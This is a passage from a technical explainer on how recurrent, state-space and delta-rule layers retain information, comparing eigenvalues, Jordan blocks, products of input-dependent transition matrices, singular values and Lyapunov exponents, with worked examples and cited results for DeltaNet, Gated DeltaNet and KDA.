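The last column shows the drawback, since no practical network could hold values that large. The limit of 1 for normal matrices also depends on noise, because without it a normal matrix can store as many inputs as it has units. Rounding is the main source of noise in a digital layer, so the advantage of chains should matter most at low precision.

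*Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) points out that the simplest source of non-normality is asymmetry, where one unit influences another more than the reverse. This is why non-normality is common. Jarne found it in the trained nonlinear networks discussed earlier, although the training did not require it. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* reports strongly non-normal activity in models fitted to recordings from a motor-planning area of the mouse brain. In these models, the activity first follows amplifying directions and then settles into one of two stable states, one per choice.

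*Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) checks for amplification in continuous-time networks using the eigenvalues of the matrix's symmetric part, the average of the matrix and its transpose. For a discrete-time recurrence, the equivalent check is whether the largest singular value exceeds 1.

### Jordan blocks in state-space layers

Dadwal's 2026 workshop paper *The Illusion of State* applies the same idea to state-space models. Retention after k steps follows kᵐ⁻¹ρᵏ up to constant factors, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude and m is the size of the dominant Jordan block. This law describes long-run retention. For the delay line, ρ is zero and the law correctly predicts that nothing remains after 100 steps, but it does not describe retention during the first 100, which are the steps that matter.

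In Dadwal's experiments, non-diagonalizable matrices substantially improved associative recall but made counting tasks worse. The powers of the 2×2 block suggest a reason. Two states that start at right angles are only about one degree apart after 50 steps, because the growing upper-right entry pushes both toward the same direction. The layer still responds strongly to an old input, but two different inputs become hard to tell apart. Liang and Song prove that states align in the same way in the critically damped version of Mamba-3, which is a Jordan block and failed on parity.

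Liang and Song also prove that critical damping gives the fastest eventual decay. This does not contradict Dadwal's finding of longer memory, because they hold the oscillator's natural frequency fixed, so the eigenvalue changes with the damping, while Dadwal compares blocks with the same eigenvalue.

Large blocks also produce very large values. In a block of size 10 with eigenvalue 0.9, the corner entry reaches about 140 million at around step 90. Dadwal reports that layer normalization suppresses this growth and preserves the longer memory.

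S4D, the Linear Recurrent Unit and Mamba avoid the problem by keeping the transition matrix diagonal. The eigenvectors are then the coordinate axes, m is 1, and no mode can grow before it fades. Such a layer can still produce a delayed or rising response, such as 100·0.9ᵏ − 100·0.89ᵏ, but the large coefficients come from its input and output weights, so listing |cⱼbⱼ| beside each timescale reveals them. Stacking layers can bring the rise back, as the two stacked modes at 0.99 did.

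### Matrices that change at every token

With a fixed matrix, one can always compute Aᵏ and see what survives. In an input-dependent recurrence, the layer multiplies different matrices, and the eigenvalues of each may have almost nothing to do with those of the product unless the matrices share their eigenvectors, as Mamba's do. Take

M₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and M₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

The matrices M₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and M₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]] have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice erases any state. But M₂ moves the first coordinate into the second and doubles it, and M₁ moves it back and doubles it again. Their product M₁M₂ is [[4, 0], [0, 0]], which has an eigenvalue of 4. A layer that alternates between them, starting with M₂, would quadruple the first coordinate of its state every two tokens, even though the eigenvalues at every token suggest complete forgetting.

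### What the delta rule erases

Delta-rule layers are the main language-model layers in which this matters. Their state S is a matrix that returns a value when multiplied by a key. Plain linear attention only adds to it. As Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) explain in *Gated Delta Networks*, the delta rule, which dates from 1960, first looks up what the state already returns for the current key k and then writes a correction toward the new value v:

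Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The write rate β sets how much of the old value the layer replaces. If the state holds 3 under a key and the same key arrives with 5, a running sum would hold 8, while the delta rule gives 5 with β = 1 and 4 with β = ½. Each update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value the state returns for the key and the new value, with β as the learning rate.

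The two-number state from the section on recall held 3 and 5, and storing 4 under the key (0.6, 0.8) made that key return 9.8. With the delta rule and β = 1, the state becomes (1.92, 3.56), and the new key returns exactly 4. But the first key now returns 1.92 instead of 3, and the second 3.56 instead of 5, because both overlap with the new key.

DeltaNet uses this rule without any other forgetting. It received little attention until *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) made it fast enough to train on language. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the old state by a retention factor α as well, as Mamba-2 does, so that it can clear everything at once. Its transition matrix is

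α(I − βkkᵀ)

If k has length 1, the matrix maps k to α(k − βk) = α(1 − β)k, because kᵀk = 1. It maps any vector u orthogonal to k to αu, because kᵀu = 0. With a key dimension of d, the matrix therefore has the eigenvalue α(1 − β) once and the eigenvalue α with multiplicity d − 1.

The direction of the key affects how long the layer remembers, but it doesn't change these eigenvalues. If d = 128, α = 1 and β = ½ at every token, one eigenvalue is ½ and the other 127 are 1, so the histogram of eigenvalues is the same for any sequence of keys. If every token has the same key, the memory along that key's direction halves at each token, and the memory along the other 127 directions never fades. If the keys cycle through 128 perpendicular directions, the memory along each direction halves once every 128 tokens, which gives all of them a timescale of 185 tokens.

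Single-step eigenvalues do determine the total log decay across all directions. The determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants, so the sum of ln|λ| over all directions adds exactly from token to token. In both cases here, the sum is −0.69 per token. The keys determine how this loss is divided among the directions.

### Keys at an angle

A two-dimensional example shows what happens between these extremes. With α = β = 1, each matrix erases the component along its key and leaves the perpendicular component alone, so its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. If the layer alternates between two keys 45 degrees apart, the first matrix leaves only a state perpendicular to the first key. The second matrix erases that state's component along the second key, leaving cos 45° = 71% of its length. Applying the first matrix again leaves 71% of what remains. The product of the two matrices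 therefore has an eigenvalue of ½, and each repetition of the pair halves the state, even though the eigenvalue of 1 in each separate matrix would suggest a memory that never fades.

With β = 2, the matrix reverses the component along the key instead of erasing it. The matrix is then a reflection, with eigenvalues −1 and 1, and the product of two such reflections is a rotation by twice the angle between their keys.

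| Angle between the keys | Kept per pair of tokens (β = 1) | Rotation per pair of tokens (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0° |
| 30° | 75% | 60° |
| 45° | 50% | 90° |
| 90° | 0% | 180° |

The single-step eigenvalues are the same in every row. *DeltaProduct* (2025) uses this by applying several delta-rule steps per token, so a single token can rotate the state.

In *MIRA*, Luo, Ullah and colleagues (2026) take real eigenvalues as a sign that an architecture can't represent oscillating modes. They list the eigenvalue ranges of several designs, including values above 0 and up to 1 for DeltaNet, and train single-layer models to predict an oscillating signal. Mamba and RWKV-7, another recurrent design, did worse than the paper's own architecture, which allows complex eigenvalues. But the experiment doesn't include DeltaNet, and real eigenvalues at every token don't rule out rotation over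 several tokens when the keys change direction. For example, three DeltaNet matrices with β = ½ and keys at 0, 60 and 120 degrees each have the eigenvalues ½ and 1, yet their product has a complex pair that turns the state by about 6 degrees. The product also shrinks the state by 65%, so it would be a poor oscillator.

### One retention factor per channel

Kimi Delta Attention, or KDA, gives each channel of the key its own retention factor. Its transition matrix, which *FG²-GDN* (2026) sets beside that of Gated DeltaNet, is

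(I − βkkᵀ)·Diag(α₁, …, α_d)

The layer can then preserve some channels while others fade. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that the layer reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all the factors are equal, and that a single number β still controls the correction for all channels.

In Gated DeltaNet, α is a single number, so the α's factor out of the product over many tokens, leaving only the keys and write rates inside. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that KDA's use of different factors for different channels usually prevents this and also makes the matrix asymmetric. The eigenvalues of even a single KDA step can therefore be a poor measure of retention. With β = 1, a key at 45 degrees to both axes, and retention factors of 1 and 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0 and 0.55, but the state that is retained best keeps 71% of its length.

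With the usual factors between 0 and 1, KDA's eigenvalues are still real. Siems and colleagues allow factors from −1 to 1 and β from 0 to 2. A negative factor reflects a channel and the key supplies another reflection, so one token can produce a rotation that took two tokens in the table above. For example, factors of −1 and 1 with β = 2 and a key at 45 degrees rotate the state by 90 degrees. A complex pair of eigenvalues requires at least one negative factor and β above 1, and each matrix can have at most one such pair. As with Mamba's extended range, the gain is mainly in state tracking.

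### Measurements on trained delta-rule models

Siems and colleagues looked for these rotations in trained models. In a model that had learned to follow three shuffled objects, one head had β close to 2, retention factors close to −1 or 1, and complex eigenvalues near the unit circle, as the construction predicts. They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens of web text. Its retention factors started near 1, but some became negative during training, mostly in the early layers. β rose above 1 in every layer, but most often in the first two, which also had most of the complex eigenvalues.

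It is less clear what the rotations do there. The model averaged 54.06% on standard benchmarks, compared with 54.09% for ordinary KDA, and Siems and colleagues leave open what the new eigenvalues do. Counting the complex eigenvalues at each token also doesn't show whether any rotation lasts, because the next token may have a different key and different factors.

Their audio experiment is easier to interpret. One-layer models received half a bar of a repeating rhythm and then had to continue it with only zeros as input. At 264 steps, almost twice the longest training length, the extended KDA's signal-to-noise ratio was 38 decibels, compared with 3 for a transformer. KDA versions without both extensions failed. Because the input is constant after the opening, the layer should apply nearly the same matrix at every step, so its eigenvalues do describe its behavior. Continuing a rhythm requires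 complex eigenvalues near the unit circle.

Retrieval tests show how the surrounding text affects recall. Yang and colleagues had 1.3-billion-parameter models find an item in a long text, and the table gives the models' accuracy at 4,000 tokens. The passkey test surrounds the item with a few repeated filler sentences, while the other two tests use essays.

| Model | Passkey in filler | Number in essays | Long identifier in essays |
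|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 99.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 65.4% | 56.2% | 4.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.4% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

DeltaNet's fall from 99.0% to 18.6% fits the idea that keys determine what survives. Repeated filler should produce the same few keys, which don't overwrite what is stored in the passkey's direction, while essays produce many different keys, each of which may overwrite part of the number. Yang and colleagues instead argue that DeltaNet is weak on real text because it can't clear old content quickly. Gated DeltaNet's 92.2% favors their explanation, since its extra factor below 1 can remove clutter but can't restore an overwritten value. But the models learned different keys, so the table alone can't rule out overwriting.

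Lowering the write rate β also lengthens memory. In the example with 128 perpendicular keys, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 lengthens the timescale from 185 to about 1,200 tokens. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) measured β in DeltaNet models that read tables. The models lowered β as the sequence went on, and training on longer sequences lowered it further, especially in deeper layers. Models trained on shorter sequences kept β too high on longer ones. These results are consistent with the calculation, in which a lower β gives longer memory, but converting β into a number of tokens also requires knowing the keys.

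Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralShift*, measured both together. They ran Gated DeltaNet models on texts with a hidden item, recorded α, β and k at every token, and multiplied all the transition matrices between the item and the question. They computed the singular values of the product and counted a direction as slow if it kept at least 1/e of its length over the whole distance. They then measured how much of the item's key lay in the slow directions.

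The comparison is between models that had ordinary further training on longer texts and models whose retention factors were adjusted first. The table covers 96 heads. Its first two rows are for the longest distance at each length, the third averages over four positions of the item, and the last averages over three retrieval tasks.

| | 8K, ordinary | 8K, adjusted | 32K, ordinary | 32K, adjusted |
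|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads with a slow direction | 18 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Slow directions in total | 1,036 | 1,308 | 984 | 1,109 |
| Share of the item's key in slow directions | 10.1% | 15.0% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| Retrieval score | 8.6 | 32.9 | 10.1 | 30.5 |

The slow heads have about 60 slow directions each, with or without the adjustment, so the adjustment seems to have made whole heads slow. This is expected because α scales every direction in a head equally. For a direction to keep 1/e of its initial value over the longest distance, 26,195 tokens, α must average at least 0.99996, even if the keys erase nothing.

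The share of the key in slow directions rose by half at 8K and nearly doubled at 32K, which may partly explain why retrieval improved far more than the number of slow directions did. Some of the rise in share comes simply from more heads having a slow direction, since heads without one count as zero, but the number of heads with one rose by only about a quarter.

The training data and random seed were the same in each pair, so the adjustment probably caused the improvement, but there is only one pair per length. Liu and colleagues call the model a pure Gated DeltaNet in one place and a hybrid with attention in another. If it is a hybrid, the attention layers could do some of the retrieving. In a separate test on a pure Gated DeltaNet extended from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the adjustment raised a similar score from 6.4 to 10.6, which is still very low.

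### Measuring the product instead of the steps

Singular values of the product can be used for any stretch of text and any transition matrices. Lyapunov exponents extend them to the long run. Each exponent is the limit of the logarithm of a singular value divided by the number of steps, as that number grows. A negative exponent corresponds to a timescale of −1 divided by the exponent. For a fixed matrix, the exponents are ln|λ|, so this timescale generalizes the one used for every model so far.

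| Recurrence | Eigenvalues at each step | Timescale from the largest Lyapunov exponent | Largest singular value over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay line of 100 units | 0 | 0 steps | 1 |
| Jordan block at 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.5 steps | 3.9 |
| Alternating keys 45° apart, β = 1 | 0 and 1 | 2.9 steps | 0.044 |
| Alternating M₁ and M₂ | 0 | none (doubles at each step) | 1,024 |

Lyapunov exponents correct the misleading eigenvalues of the two alternating recurrences. They don't do this for the delay line and the Jordan block, because they measure long-run behavior and the important behavior of these two happens earlier. The singular values of the product of the transition matrices over a chosen number of steps work for all four examples.

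Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, computed the Lyapunov exponents of nonlinear networks during training and found that they reliably indicated whether training was stable. Using them as timescales for text is harder. *Fading memory as inductive bias in residual recurrent networks* (2023) defines memory timescales through the exponents but notes that the analysis isn't easy for most input-driven networks. *Constraints on parameter choices for successful reservoir computing* (2022) avoids this difficulty by treating successive matrices as independent random draws, for which a theorem guarantees a definite limit. But the words of a text are far from independent, and a text may end long before the exponents get close to a limit.

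Even exact singular values omit the reading. Suppose a DeltaNet layer stores a value under a key and then rotates its state by 90 degrees in the plane that contains this key. All singular values are 1, so nothing is lost, yet the original key returns zero and a key at right angles returns the full value, possibly with its sign reversed. For a query q at token t and a key stored at token j, the number to compute is

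kⱼᵀAⱼ₊₁Aⱼ₊₂…Aₜqₜ

This is the share of the correction written at token j that reading with the query recovers, so it combines writing, retention and reading. It takes little compute, because we can start from the query and multiply backwards one token at a time without forming the full product.

Like Mamba's eigenvalue products, this number applies only to the original text, because editing the text also changes the transition matrices. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measured Effective Remembrance by running the whole model with and without the early tokens, which includes those changes. Their method can't attribute the effect to a particular layer, so the two measurements are most useful together.
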